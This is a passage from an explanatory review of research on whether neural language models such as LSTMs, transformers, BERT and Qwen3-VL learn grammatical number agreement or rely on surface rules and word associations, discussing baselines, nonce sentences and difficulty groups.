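| The first noun | offres | plural | 69.5 | 83.7 |
| The last noun | directeur | singular | 88.6 | 77.5 |
| The last word marked for number | a | singular | 60.3 | 66.9 |
| The majority of marked words | le, directeur, a (against les, offres) | singular | 70.0 | 75.9 |
| The noun before the nearest "que" | offres | plural | 95.7 | 91.6 |
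| Nothing (always singular) | none | singular | 65.1 | 69.7 |

In the same study, the LSTM scored 82.1 percent on participles and 94.3 percent on subject-verb agreement, while the transformer scored 94.6 and 98.9 percent. Two of the rules beat the LSTM on participles, and one of them, which uses the noun before "que", also beat the transformer by about a point. No rule beat either model on subject-verb agreement, so Li and colleagues' claim that surface rules outperform a strong LSTM is true only of participles.

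Agreeing with the last marked word works less well than always choosing the singular, so a model that beats this rule hasn't achieved much. Agreeing with the first noun works poorly for participles because the relative clause usually modifies the object of the main clause. In "Le directeur a relu les offres qu'il a acceptées" (the director reread the offers that he accepted), the first noun is "directeur", but the participle agrees with "offres". Agreeing with the last noun works well because the subject of the relative clause is often a pronoun, like "il" here, which leaves "offres" as the last noun. In 64 percent of the participle sentences, only three or four words come between cue and target.

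The rule of agreeing with the noun before "que" comes close to the grammatical one, because that noun is usually the one "que" stands for. It can go wrong when the noun "que" stands for has a modifier containing another noun, as in "moments de bonheur" (moments of happiness). A model that had learned this rule would have learned part of French grammar, that "que" links a noun to a participle. But it would not have learned how words group into phrases, so it couldn't identify "de bonheur" as a modifier of "moments".

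At least one of the five rules gives the right form in 98.6 percent of the participle sentences and 99.0 percent of the subject-verb sentences. But each trial has only two possible answers, so at least one of five coin tosses would be right 97 percent of the time. These figures are therefore weak evidence that the rules together could replace a language model. Most of the difficulty in combining the rules would be knowing which one to trust in each sentence.

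### Difficulty groups

A high average can hide failure on the sentences where surface rules don't work. The 2021 study sorted its test sentences by how many rules give the right form. Sentences where fewer rules work are harder. These examples use the study's original four rules, and the right form is plural in all of them.

| Rules that work | Example | Which rules |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Les offres que les directeurs ont acceptées (the offers that the directors accepted) | all |
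| 3 | Le nombre d'offres qu'ils ont acceptées (the number of offers that they accepted) | last noun, last marked word, majority |
| 2 | Les offres qu'il a acceptées (the offers that he accepted) | first noun, last noun |
| 1 | Les offres que le directeur a acceptées (the offers that the director accepted) | first noun |
| 0 | Le nombre d'offres que le directeur a acceptées (the number of offers that the director accepted) | none |

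A sentence's difficulty group depends on which rules are on the list. The sentence in the bottom row moves to an easier group once the list includes agreement with the noun before "que", because that noun is "offres". Adding this rule moved 2,162 of the 3,149 sentences out of the hardest group, leaving 987. For all five rules to fail, the sentence needs another noun between "offres" and "que", as in "Le nombre d'offres d'emploi que le directeur a acceptées" (the number of job offers that the director accepted).

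All five rules also fail on a subject-verb example from Li and colleagues. It begins "Ce soir les hommes" (tonight the men), continues with a clause about the road where the speaker posted them and the king who must follow it, and then reaches the verb, "prendront" (will take). The first noun, "soir" (evening), the last noun, "roi" (king), and the noun before the nearest "que", "route" (road), are all singular, as are most of the words marked for number. The verb is plural because its subject is "les hommes", near the start.

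The next table gives accuracy in percent for each group under the five rules, averaged over five training runs of each model.

| Rules that work | Participle sentences | LSTM | Transformer | Subject-verb sentences | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32,149 | 95.3 | 99.2 | 14,708 | 98.6 | 99.6 |
| 4 | 12,711 | 85.9 | 96.5 | 3,799 | 95.2 | 99.0 |
| 3 | 9,159 | 71.9 | 91.6 | 4,189 | 91.3 | 98.4 |
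| 2 | 10,621 | 62.2 | 87.6 | 3,166 | 84.8 | 97.7 |
| 1 | 2,870 | 37.4 | 77.9 | 1,451 | 81.2 | 96.8 |
| 0 | 987 | 40.2 | 76.1 | 269 | 74.7 | 94.1 |

Both models generally do worse as fewer of the simple rules give the right form, but the drop varies widely. On the hardest participle sentences, the LSTM scores below the 50 percent expected from guessing, while the transformer still gets three quarters right. On subject-verb agreement, the transformer loses only 5.5 points from the easiest group to the hardest. The LSTM got 74.7 percent of the hardest subject-verb sentences right, although Li and colleagues describe it as below chance on the hardest cases of both kinds.

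They conclude that transformers capture syntactic information that LSTMs miss, but warn that the comparison isn't entirely fair because their transformer had about 127 million parameters and their LSTM only 48 million. This is a serious concern, given Kuncoro and colleagues' results for LSTMs of different sizes.

Distance matters as well, though less. On the participle set in the 2021 study, accuracy was highest when three or four words separated cue and target, at 82.9 percent for the LSTM and 95.1 percent for the transformer. It fell to 69.3 and 83.1 percent at 13 or 14 words. Accuracy was also below its peak in the shortest sentences, where the subject follows the verb and only "que" and the auxiliary separate cue and target. There the LSTM scored 73.1 percent and the transformer 88.0 percent. The auxiliary in these sentences often differs in number from the participle right after it,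 and when it did, the LSTM got 41.9 percent right and the transformer 80 percent.

### Scrambled prefixes

The 2021 study also tested how much the models depended on word order. The researchers shuffled the words of each prefix, so that "Les offres que le directeur a" might become "directeur a Les que offres le", and then compared the two forms of the participle as before. Accuracy is in percent, and the groups are based on four rules.

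| Rules that work | LSTM, original | LSTM, scrambled | Transformer, original | Transformer, scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96.4 | 87.0 | 99.0 | 88.0 |
| 3 | 84.0 | 73.6 | 95.1 | 73.9 |
| 2 | 66.5 | 52.0 | 89.5 | 54.8 |
| 1 | 55.7 | 35.3 | 84.2 | 37.4 |
| 0 | 34.9 | 30.2 | 74.1 | 32.6 |
| All | 80.8 | 69.0 | 93.5 | 70.4 |

Scrambling the words lowered the transformer's score in the hardest group by 41.5 points and the LSTM's by fewer than five. After scrambling, the two models scored almost the same in every group. This is good evidence that the transformer's advantage on hard sentences comes from word order.

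The scrambling test doesn't show that the advantage comes from syntax, because most surface rules also use word order. In the scrambled example above, the noun before "que" is "directeur", so the rule that uses that noun now gives the wrong answer too. Before scrambling, the rule was right in about two thirds of the hardest sentences. A transformer that used only this rule would also have lost much of its accuracy. Some of the loss may be simply because a random string of words is unlike anything in the training text.

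The researchers note that both models remain accurate on the easy sentences even when the words are scrambled. But a system that always chose the singular form, without seeing any input, could score above 88 percent on the easiest group, because nearly all the sentences in that group are singular.

### Hard sentences are mostly plural

Li and colleagues found that the targets are mostly singular in the easiest groups and mostly plural in the hardest. For participle agreement, 94 percent of the targets in the easiest group are singular and 99 percent in the hardest are plural. For subject-verb agreement, the corresponding figures are 91 and 96 percent.

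This follows from how the groups are made. Most nouns in ordinary text are singular, so a singular cue usually has singular words around it, and the surface rules work. A plural cue is more likely to have singular words around it, and then the rules fail. A singular target can be in the hardest group only if plural words occupy all the positions the rules use, which happens in only about ten of the 987 sentences.

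An always-singular system would therefore score about 94 percent on the easiest participle group and about 1 percent on the hardest. Its accuracy would fall much more steeply than the LSTM's, although it doesn't use the sentence. A model that merely leans towards the singular will show a smaller fall of the same kind.

By a rough estimate from the published scores, grammatical number could account for about two thirds of the LSTM's fall in accuracy from the easiest group to the hardest, and about half of the transformer's. On participles, the LSTM got 95.4 percent of singular targets right and 57.2 percent of plural ones. If those rates had held in every group, it would have scored 93.1 percent on the easiest group and 57.6 percent on the hardest, a fall of 35.5 points, compared with an actual fall of 55.1. The transformer's rates were 99.2 and 86.2 percent, which would give a fall of 12.1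 points, compared with an actual fall of 23.1.

These shares are probably too high, since plural targets score badly partly because so many of them are in the hard groups. Separating the effects of number and group requires scoring each number within each group. Li and colleagues report accuracy by group and by number, but not by both at once. The easiest participle group should contain roughly 1,900 plural targets and the hardest about 980, enough for a comparison. Balanced accuracy within each group wouldn't help much, since about ten singular sentences would determine half of the hardest group's score.

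The imbalance also weakens the claim that a model needs an abstract representation of the sentence to succeed in the hardest group. A sixth rule would be to choose the plural if any noun before the target is plural. This rule gets every plural target right, because the cue is itself a plural noun before the target, so it would score at least 99 percent on the hardest participle sentences without any syntax. Neither French study includes it. The transformer clearly doesn't follow this rule, because the rule makes mistakes only on singular targets and the transformer makes most of its mistakes on plural ones. But this is clear only from which sentences the transformer gets wrong, not from its score on the hardest group.

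The subject-verb results are harder to explain without syntax. All five rules are wrong on every sentence in the hardest group, and because that group is 96 percent plural, a preference for the singular could only lower the score. The transformer still got 94.1 percent of the group right.

### Linear rules in English templates

Templates can balance singular and plural, but the first-noun rule solves most of Marvin and Linzen's constructions. BLiMP, another English template set, has the same weakness. Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues examined its 67 subsets of 1,000 sentence pairs each in *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023). Six of the subsets test subject-verb agreement. In four of these, the verb comes directly after its subject, so even a model that uses only the previous word could learn to solve them. The other two put a second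 noun between subject and verb.

In all six of BLiMP's subject-verb agreement subsets, the subject is the leftmost noun, so the rule "agree with the leftmost noun" would solve them all. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues derive this from the form of the templates and don't report a score for the rule. They did score cruder rules on these subsets, such as choosing the sentence in which an odd number of words end in "s", and those reached only about 50 to 73 percent. The cruder rules depend on spelling, which may be why they do badly. Applying the leftmost-noun rule requires knowing that "children" is plural.

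Zorro, a similar test set with a smaller vocabulary suitable for models trained on speech to children, provides direct evidence. One rule for its agreement sentences checks whether the second word, the subject noun, ends in "s". This rule got 96.2 percent of the sentences right when a relative clause separated the subject and verb, and 98.4 percent when a prepositional phrase did. It failed mainly on "feet" and "children".

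Vázquez Martínez and colleagues examined the test sentences and wrote a rule for nearly every subset. Together, these rules scored 84.35 percent on BLiMP and 93.97 percent on Zorro. This shows that the tests can be solved without syntax. It is weaker evidence about whether a model would find such rules, because a model trained on ordinary text has not been fitted to the tests.

#### What n-gram models achieve

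An n-gram model is a fairer baseline, since it learns from text like a neural model. The BLiMP paper had already tested a five-gram model trained on 3.1 billion tokens of news. This model was only slightly behind the neural models on the four agreement subsets where the subject and verb are adjacent. It scored far below chance on the two subsets with an intervening noun, because the words in its short window favoured agreement with the wrong noun. The neural models also did up to 20.5 points better on the adjacent subsets than on the others. Therefore, only the subsets with an intervening noun can show whether a model has learned more than associations between neighbouring words.

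Vázquez Martínez and colleagues then trained two five-gram models on a collection of English speech to children, one using the words and the other using only their word classes. They compared both with BabyBERTa, a small transformer trained on the same text. The table gives percent accuracy on the six agreement subsets, where guessing would give 50.

| BLiMP subset | BabyBERTa | Five-gram, words | Five-gram, word classes |
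|---|---|---|---|
| Noun in a phrase between subject and verb | 29.0 | 26.2 | 21.4 |
| Noun in a relative clause between subject and verb | 35.6 | 28.3 | 30.4 |
| Adjacent, irregular plurals, first subset | 67.9 | 33.4 | 51.7 |
| Adjacent, irregular plurals, second subset | 66.2 | 51.0 | 51.9 |
| Adjacent, regular plurals, first subset | 68.8 | 39.9 | 51.1 |
| Adjacent, regular plurals, second subset | 60.1 | 51.0 | 55.6 |

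BabyBERTa beat both five-gram models on all six. But it was well below chance when another noun came between subject and verb, so it can't have been following the rule of agreeing with the leftmost noun, which would solve the whole test.

The paper's main result, that simple baselines can match a neural model, rests on other parts of the two test sets. At least one of the five-gram models beat BabyBERTa on 11 of Zorro's 23 subsets. For BLiMP, the paper's text gives 21 of 67 subsets, but its summary table gives 23. The text also gives the five-gram word model's average on Zorro as 78.91 percent, but according to the tables that is BabyBERTa's score, and the five-gram model got 63.44 percent.

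The second discrepancy weakens the argument that Zorro is a much easier test than BLiMP. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues cite as a sign of this the contrast between 78.91 percent on Zorro and the news-trained five-gram model's 60.5 percent on BLiMP. With the figure from the tables, the gap shrinks from 18 points to three. Their conclusion still has some support, because the hand-written rules do better on Zorro and the five-gram models win on a larger share of its subsets.

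They also report a score that counts a pair as correct if either five-gram model gets it right. On BLiMP this score is 68.32 percent, higher than BabyBERTa's average of 60.72 percent. They call the comparison unfair, and they are right, because two independent coin tosses would score 75 percent by the same method.

Kodner and Gupta (2020), in *Overestimation of Syntactic Representation in Neural Language Models*, argue that a test of syntax should come with proof that models without syntax fail it. Their example comes from outside agreement. Earlier researchers had given LSTMs a little extra training on sentences with one structure and found that new sentences with the same structure then became more predictable than sentences with other structures. They took this as a sign that the LSTMs represented the structures. Kodner and Gupta found an effect in the same direction for six of seven sentence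 types with an n-gram model, and also for six of seven with LSTMs whose extra training sentences had their words shuffled. The effects were weaker than in the original experiment, but nobody had said in advance how strong an effect would count as evidence of syntax.

### Matching a rule's score and using the rule

If a simple baseline passes a test, passing can't prove that a model uses syntax, but the neural model may still have passed in a different way. Agreeing with the noun before "que" gives the right participle in 95.7 percent of the French sentences, and the transformer gets 94.6 percent right, but two systems with nearly equal scores can make quite different mistakes.

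Frequent matches between the model's choices and the rule's are also weak evidence that the model follows the rule. Two systems that are each right 95 percent of the time, with unrelated errors, will make the same choice in 90.5 percent of trials. The informative sentences are the ones the rule gets wrong, because a model that follows the rule should fail on nearly all of them, while a model that tracks structure should pass most of them.

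The published figures allow part of this check. The noun before "que" has the wrong number in about 2,945 of the participle sentences. These include all 987 sentences of the hardest group, since none of the five rules works there. The transformer got 76.1 percent of the 987 right, or about 750, so it departed from the rule and chose the correct form in at least a quarter of the cases where the rule fails. Only item-by-item results would show how it did on the other 1,958. The LSTM got about 400 of the 987 right, which could also come from a preference for the plural in some contexts or from noise.

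A researcher can also choose sentences for which two explanations predict different forms, such as some where the first-noun rule fails and others where the last-noun rule fails. A model that passes both kinds isn't relying on either rule alone, but it could still be weighing several rules against each other. Such a mixture would produce roughly the steady loss of accuracy from group to group seen in the French results, but so would a model that tracks structure and sometimes makes errors because of nearby words.

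Errors on nested sentences can help narrow down what a network has learned. *Can RNNs Learn Recursive Nested Subject-Verb Agreements?* (2021) trained six types of recurrent network on an artificial grammar that varied sentence length independently of nesting depth. All six handled subjects and verbs that were further apart than in training, but none reliably handled deeper nesting. The LSTM-based networks among them tended to get the outermost and innermost verbs right and the middle ones wrong.

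An English sentence with the same nesting is "The key that the men who the dog chases hold is lost". The innermost verb, "chases", agrees with the last noun, "dog", and the outermost verb, "is", agrees with the first noun, "key". The middle verb, "hold", agrees with "men", but the first-noun and last-noun rules both wrongly predict "holds". A model that combined these two rules would therefore do well on the innermost and outermost verbs and poorly on the middle one. Averaging the results over all the verbs would have hidden this pattern.

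A model and a simple rule can fail on the same sentences even if they work differently, so shared errors don't prove that the model uses the rule. Hiding particular words from the model and checking whether its choice changes gives more direct evidence of which words it uses.

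## Lexical cues: when the words suggest the form

The surface rules for French and English use only the order and number of the words before the target. A model can also choose the right form using the particular words in the sentence. Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018), in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*, give the example "dogs in the neighbourhood often bark", where the trial compares "bark" with "barks". Dogs bark and neighbourhoods don't, so "bark" occurs near "dogs" in ordinary text far more often than "barks" occurs near "neighbourhood". A model that has learned this association will choose "bark" without identifying the subject.

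Adding attractors doesn't remove this confound. "Neighbourhood" is an attractor, so the last-noun rule fails on the sentence, but the association between dogs and barking still gives the right form. Most natural sentences contain some cues of this kind, because writers choose verbs that suit their subjects.

### Early evidence from reduced vocabularies

Bernardy and Lappin (2017), in *Using Deep Neural Networks to Learn Syntactic Agreement*, tested how much networks depend on particular words. They trained networks on a corpus of about 24 million present-tense verbs from Wikipedia to predict whether the next verb was singular or plural. In one version of the text, they kept only the 100 most common words and replaced every other word with a label for its category and number. "The keys to the cabinet" would become something like "the [plural noun] to the [singular noun]".

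They expected the labels to help by showing each noun's number directly and leaving out irrelevant detail, but accuracy fell for both types of network they tested. Increasing the vocabulary to 100,000 words generally improved the LSTM further. They concluded that networks learn agreement better from rich information about individual words than from text that highlights the grammar, and that the networks may also use word meanings.

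The experiment is only indirect evidence about whether networks match verbs to plausible subjects, such as "bark" to "dogs". The networks had to predict whether the verb would be singular or plural before seeing it, so they could not check which noun suited it. The labels also removed grammatical information. "Say" can introduce a clause with its own subject and "chase" can't, but both would have the same label. Without this distinction, a network would be worse at detecting where clauses begin, and its accuracy would fall even if it never used meaning.

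Bernardy and Lappin also trained a language model on the text with 100 words and labels. It chose the right form much more often than Linzen and colleagues' language model, but was less accurate than their best network trained on number alone. A model can therefore learn a good deal about agreement with almost no content words, so word associations are less likely to be the whole explanation for high scores.

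### Sentences without meaning

In 1957, the linguist Noam Chomsky used the sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" to argue that a sentence can be grammatical without being meaningful. Gulordava and colleagues turned this into a test. If a model has learned the structural rule, it should choose the right verb even when the sentence makes no sense. They built their nonce sentences from treebanks in Italian, English, Hebrew and Russian:

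1. Find pairs of words that are linked grammatically and have at least three words between them.
2. Keep only the constructions in which the two words always match in number, with at least ten singular and ten plural examples of each.
3. Keep the sentences in which every word from cue to target is in the model's vocabulary, along with the target's other form.
4. Replace each noun, verb, adjective, adverb, name and numeral with a random word of the same category and inflection from the treebank. Leave words such as "the", "that" and "of" in place.
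5. Exclude any replacement that belongs to another category more than 10 percent of the time, such as a form that is often both a noun and a verb.
6. Repeat the replacement to get nine nonce versions of each sentence.

Replacing the content words in "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" produced "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". The first verb, "stays", is the cue, and the second, "finds", is the target, which must agree with it. The trial compares "finds" with "find".

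They tested LSTM language models trained on 90 million words of Wikipedia in each language, and compared them with three baselines. The unigram baseline always picks the form of the target that is more frequent in the training text. The second baseline is a five-gram model, and the third is an LSTM that receives only a window of five words. For each model, the table gives percent accuracy on the original sentences, then on the nonce ones. The LSTM scores are averages over five models.

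| Language | Original sentences | Unigram | Five-gram | LSTM, five-word window | LSTM, full prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 119 | 54.6 → 54.1 | 63.9 → 52.8 | 81.8 → 78.0 | 92.1 → 85.5 |
| English | 41 | 65.9 → 42.5 | 63.4 → 43.4 | 70.2 → 58.2 | 81.0 → 74.1 |
| Hebrew | 373 | 67.8 → 63.1 | 72.1 → 61.7 | 90.9 → 77.5 | 94.7 → 80.8 |
| Russian | 442 | 60.2 → 54.0 | 73.5 → 56.8 | 91.5 → 85.7 | 96.1 → 88.8 |

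The five-gram model did about as well as the unigram baseline on nonce sentences because it had never seen most of the random word combinations. The full LSTM's accuracy fell by about seven points in Italian, English and Russian and 14 in Hebrew, but stayed far above both baselines. Gulordava and colleagues tentatively concluded that LSTMs can build abstract grammatical representations.

The result is less impressive when compared with that of the short-window LSTM, which was only 3.1 points behind the full LSTM on Russian nonce sentences and 3.3 points behind on Hebrew ones. The cue and target are 3.6 to 4.5 words apart on average, depending on the language, so the cue was often inside the window or just outside it. The longer prefix clearly helped in Italian and English, where the full LSTM led by 7.5 and 15.9 points.

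#### Forty-one English sentences

The English results rest on only 41 original sentences, so each one is worth 2.4 points of accuracy. The 369 nonce versions add new words but no new sentence structures. All 41 sentences come from two constructions. The LSTM's accuracy was 6.9 points lower on average on the nonce versions, but the two constructions changed in opposite directions. Accuracy fell from 89.6 to 68.7 percent on verbs separated from their subjects by a clause, and rose from 67.5 to 82.5 percent on second verbs like "states". The published averages imply 25 sentences of the first kind and 16 of the second.

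Accuracy probably rose because the original sentences included ambiguous ones like "if you have any questions or need", where "needs" is also grammatical as a noun. The replacement procedure avoids ambiguous words, so it removed some of these faulty trials. The English unigram baseline also fell from 65.9 to 42.5 percent, because the right form was usually the more frequent one in the original sentences but not in the nonce sentences. The nonce set is therefore harder for any model that tends to choose frequent forms, whether or not it uses meaning.

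#### What people did with the Italian sentences

Gulordava and colleagues tested native speakers, recruited online, on all 119 Italian sentences and their 1,071 nonce versions. For each sentence, participants read up to the target and chose the more plausible of the two forms. The researchers mixed in an equal number of other sentences to hide the purpose of the test, and excluded people who got more than 20 percent of the clear control items wrong. They collected an average of 9.5 answers per sentence.

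Italian speakers' accuracy fell 6.1 points, from 94.5 percent on the original sentences to 88.4 percent on the nonce ones. The LSTM's accuracy fell 6.6 points, from 92.1 to 85.5 percent. Since Italian speakers showed nearly the same drop, the LSTM's drop does not by itself prove that it relied on word meanings instead of grammar.

The results for separate constructions help explain the drop in human accuracy. One of the larger drops was on phrases with a noun, a prepositional phrase, an adverb and an adjective, where people fell from 91.5 to 79.4 percent and the LSTM from 98.5 to 76.9. One nonce example is "orto di regolamenti davvero pedonale", which means "truly pedestrian orchard of rules". The correct answer is the singular "pedonale", which agrees with "orto" (orchard), but people and the LSTM both preferred the plural "pedonali", which agrees with "regolamenti" (rules).

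The plural is grammatical. In a sensible phrase, the meaning usually shows which noun the adjective describes, so only one form of the adjective is correct. Replacing the words removes that information, and the answer key then counts a legitimate reading as an error.

Sentences that were hard for people also tended to be hard for the LSTM. The LSTM's margin tended to be larger on sentences where people chose the right form more often, and this relationship was statistically significant for both original and nonce sentences.

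### French nonce sentences

Li and colleagues applied the same procedure to their two much larger French sets, making three nonce versions of each sentence. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Agreement | Targets | LSTM, original | LSTM, nonce | Transformer, original | Transformer, nonce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb | All | 94.3 | 87.0 | 98.9 | 95.5 |
| | Singular | 98.0 | 93.7 | 99.4 | 97.1 |
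| | Plural | 85.9 | 71.6 | 97.8 | 91.9 |
| Participle | All | 82.1 | 77.1 | 94.6 | 93.9 |
| | Singular | 95.4 | 90.3 | 99.2 | 97.5 |
| | Plural | 57.2 | 52.4 | 86.2 | 87.2 |

The transformer lost 3.4 points on subject-verb agreement and 0.7 on participles. Li and colleagues give the participle loss as 1.5 points in their text, which doesn't match the scores in their table. They conclude that neither model needs lexical cues, since the losses are about as small as those Gulordava and colleagues found.

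That is fair for the transformer on participles, where even the plural targets were no harder in nonce sentences. The subject-verb result is less clear. The transformer's error rate there roughly quadrupled, from 1.1 to 4.5 percent, and the LSTM's accuracy on plural verbs fell by more than 14 points. One possible reason is that the subject-verb sentences have about twice as many words between cue and target as the participle sentences, so the model has more random words to process.

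A small loss on nonce sentences also does not rule out the surface rules. The procedure replaces a plural noun with another plural noun and keeps "que" where it was, so the first noun, the last noun and the noun before "que" all keep their number. Each of the five French rules should therefore score the same on the nonce set as on the original. A transformer that copied the number of the noun before "que", for example, would lose no accuracy. Nonce sentences test for dependence on particular words, so a tester still needs difficulty groups to test for surface rules.

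### BERT on nonce sentences with attractors

Goldberg reported in *Assessing BERT's Syntactic Abilities* (2019) that BERT did fairly well on Gulordava and colleagues' English nonce sentences, after he dropped some that didn't suit a model with access to both sides of the gap. Lasri, Lenci and Poibeau (2022), in *Does BERT really agree?*, suspected that BERT failed on particular constructions despite its good average. They filled each of Marvin and Linzen's templates with random words from a large vocabulary, making 10,000 nonce sentences per construction with equal numbers of singular and plural targets. Any noun between subject and verb had the opposite number from the subject.

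BERT lost little accuracy on constructions without an attractor. When a phrase or clause containing an attractor came between subject and verb, BERT's accuracy dropped close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. On Marvin and Linzen's own sentences, which have the same structures but sensible words, BERT did well on all constructions. It often did better on matching sentences from Wikipedia, which was part of its training text.

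BERT also did poorly on one construction without an attractor. After "The boy knows the", a noun may be the object of "knows", as in "The boy knows the mathematics lessons", or the subject of a new clause. BERT was much more accurate when the researchers added "that" after the first verb, which rules out the object reading. As in the Italian orchard example, some of the apparent failure came from uncertainty about the sentence's structure.

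In a second experiment, the researchers replaced the word at one position at a time in real Wikipedia sentences. In sentences with an attractor, replacing the verb to be predicted, or words close to it, could lower accuracy considerably. Replacing the subject noun had little effect.

This is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the confound. If BERT had chosen "bark" because dogs bark, replacing "dogs" with a random plural noun would have lowered its accuracy. The researchers think BERT relies partly on familiar word sequences near the target. Rare verbs may also explain some of the loss, since BERT often picks the more frequent form of a verb it has seldom seen.

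#### The same sentences for people

Lasri, Seminck and colleagues (2022), in *Subject Verb Agreement Error Patterns in Meaningless Sentences*, ran the comparison that the BERT study lacked. For each of nine constructions, they wrote 30 meaningless sentences and took 30 sensible ones from Marvin and Linzen. They recruited 300 people online, kept the answers of 270, and collected about 20 answers per item. Participants chose the more correct of two versions of a sentence, such as "The admissions sing" and "The admissions sings".

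People did worse on the meaningless sentences in every construction except the simplest, in which the verb directly follows its subject. Their accuracy tended to fall most when there was an attractor, but it also fell on complicated sentences without one, such as those with the target inside a relative clause. BERT's accuracy fell more than people's when there was an attractor, and it varied more from one construction to another. Human and BERT accuracy were fairly closely related across the nine constructions, with an R² of 0.61 for sensible sentences and 0.65 for meaningless ones.

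The researchers conclude that people also use meaning when they judge agreement, and that BERT depends on it more than people do. Both conclusions seem right, though nine constructions is a small sample for a correlation. Each construction also has only 30 meaningless sentences, so a single sentence changes BERT's score on that construction by more than three points.

### What nonce sentences get wrong

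Replacing words at random can break other rules of grammar. In "It stays the shuttle", the verb "stay" has an object, which it can't normally take. Gulordava and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure doesn't prevent this. *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks* (Arps, Kallmeyer and colleagues, 2023) introduces a procedure that replaces a word only with one that has occurred in the same grammatical surroundings. For example, a verb with an object is replaced only by another verb that has had an object in the treebank. Rules for each language then fix details such as "a" and "an". The paper uses native speakers' judgments to compare how often the two procedures produce grammatical sentences.

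| Language | Sentences rated | Rated grammatical, Gulordava procedure | Rated grammatical, new procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 153 | 9.5% | 72.5% |
| English | 39 | 35.9% | 78.2% |
| French | 30 | 0% | 86.7% |

The samples are small, and a single annotator rated all the French sentences. But if the figures are even roughly right, most sentences made by the older procedure aren't the grammatical nonsense that researchers intended. Li and colleagues' French nonce sets, which follow that procedure, probably share the problem.

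Mistakes in the test sentences matter less for an agreement test than the annotators' figures suggest. The annotators judged complete sentences, and one mistake anywhere makes a sentence ungrammatical, but a trial uses only the words up to the target. "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds" contains a mistake but still requires "finds" rather than "find". A mistake can matter more when it changes the apparent structure. For example, after a verb that normally has no object, a reader may take the next noun as the start of a new clause and expect a verb to go with it.

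Automatic generation can introduce errors in agreement too. *Does BERT really agree?* prints nine randomly chosen nonce sentences, one for each construction. One of them, "The decrees the cage examine happen", should have "examines". Another gives "flows" as the correct verb after "The bombings that the tune picks", although the subject is plural. These may only be slips in the printed list. If the test set contains many such items, they would explain part of BERT's poor scores on verbs after object relative clauses, but not its scores on the other constructions with attractors, for which the printed examples are correct.

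Even a fully grammatical nonce sentence is unlike a model's training text. Arps and colleagues measured how predictable their mostly grammatical nonce sentences were for mGPT, a multilingual model that works from left to right, and for a multilingual version of BERT. In all five languages, more than three quarters of the sentences were harder to predict in their nonce version than in the original, and the effect was significantly larger for mGPT. A model may handle structure worse in nonce sentences simply because the text is unfamiliar, as it may with scrambled prefixes.

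A drop on nonce sentences therefore has several possible causes:

- The model used word associations to choose the form.
- The new words made the structure ambiguous, so the "wrong" form is acceptable.
- The new sentence breaks a rule that has nothing to do with agreement.
- The right form is more often the rarer one, as in the English set.
- The model processes any unfamiliar text less well.

Nonce sentences are meant to detect only the first of these. Lasri, Seminck and colleagues reduced two of the others by removing words that can be both noun and verb and by separating verbs that take objects from verbs that don't. They also removed very rare words. BERT still lost more accuracy than people did on sentences with attractors, so this loss probably reflects some real dependence on familiar words.

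High accuracy on nonce sentences is easier to interpret than a drop in accuracy. If a model picks the right form when the words don't suggest it, it can't have needed lexical cues, even if the sentences have other flaws.

### Nouns that the model has never seen

A tester can replace only the subject with an invented noun, which avoids making the whole sentence strange. A model has no associations with a word it has never seen. Psychologists have long tested children with invented nouns, and the best known, "wug", comes from a 1958 study by Jean Berko.

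It is hard to teach a model a new word without revealing whether the word is singular or plural. If the model learns "wug" from "The wug runs", it has already seen the word with a singular verb. *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* solves this by using pictures. The study added two new words, here written [wug] and [wugs], to the vocabulary of Qwen3-VL, a model that processes both images and text, in versions with 2 and 4 billion parameters. Each word was a single unit, so the model could not use the "s" to recognise the plural.

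Every word in such a model has an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. The researchers froze the rest of the model and trained only the embeddings of the two new words. In the picture condition, captions with [wug] accompanied images of one imaginary creature, and captions with [wugs] accompanied images of two. The captions were otherwise identical, for example "Look at the [wug]" and "Look at the [wugs]". The text condition had no pictures, and phrases such as "One [wug]" and "Several [wugs]" indicated the number.

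The test used sentences with zero to three attractors, 700 pairs for each number, and 50 random starting points for the embeddings. Both versions of the model chose the right verb more often than chance at every number of attractors, in both conditions. They did clearly worse than on the same sentences with real nouns, and their accuracy fell as attractors were added. The smaller version scored 74.4 percent in the picture condition, 67.4 percent when the pictures showed a different creature, and 69.5 percent when they showed pink blobs.

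During training, the embedding of [wug] moved towards those of real singular nouns, and that of [wugs] towards those of real plural nouns. The model already predicts singular nouns for a picture of one thing, so making [wug] resemble those nouns probably improves its predictions of the captions. Once [wug] has the embedding of a singular noun, the model would make verbs agree with it as it does with other singular nouns.

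The captions never paired the new nouns with a verb that showed their number, so the model can't have relied on an association between "wug" and "runs". It must represent number in a form that different nouns share. But the model scored 74 percent, where guessing gives 50, which shows that accuracy also depends on how well the model has learned a noun. The study covers only English and two fairly small models from the same family.

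### Predictable pairings as a help in learning

The paper on the wug experiment describes a disagreement about what word-specific effects mean. Some researchers take them as evidence that models learn facts about individual words instead of abstract rules. Others think that models learn abstract rules through individual words. *Collocational bootstrapping* (Hobbs and McCoy, 2026) proposes a specific way this could happen.

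A learner who hears mostly sentences like "the dog barks" can't tell whether the verb agrees with its subject or with the nearest noun. Sentences like "the dogs in the park bark" would show that it agrees with its subject, but they are rare. Hobbs and McCoy suggest that word associations can show this too. In "the dog on the couch barks", both nouns are singular, so their number doesn't show which one the verb agrees with. But "barks" occurs with "dog" much more often than with "couch". From many such pairings, a learner could work out which position holds the verb's subject, and then apply agreement to that position whatever the noun is.

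The experiment used small transformers with about 1.6 million parameters, trained on artificial sentences with 40 nouns and 40 verbs, each in a singular and a plural form. Some sentences had a prepositional phrase before or after the subject, but the nouns in each training sentence were either all singular or all plural. The rules "agree with the subject", "agree with the last noun" and "agree with the first noun" therefore all fitted the training data perfectly.

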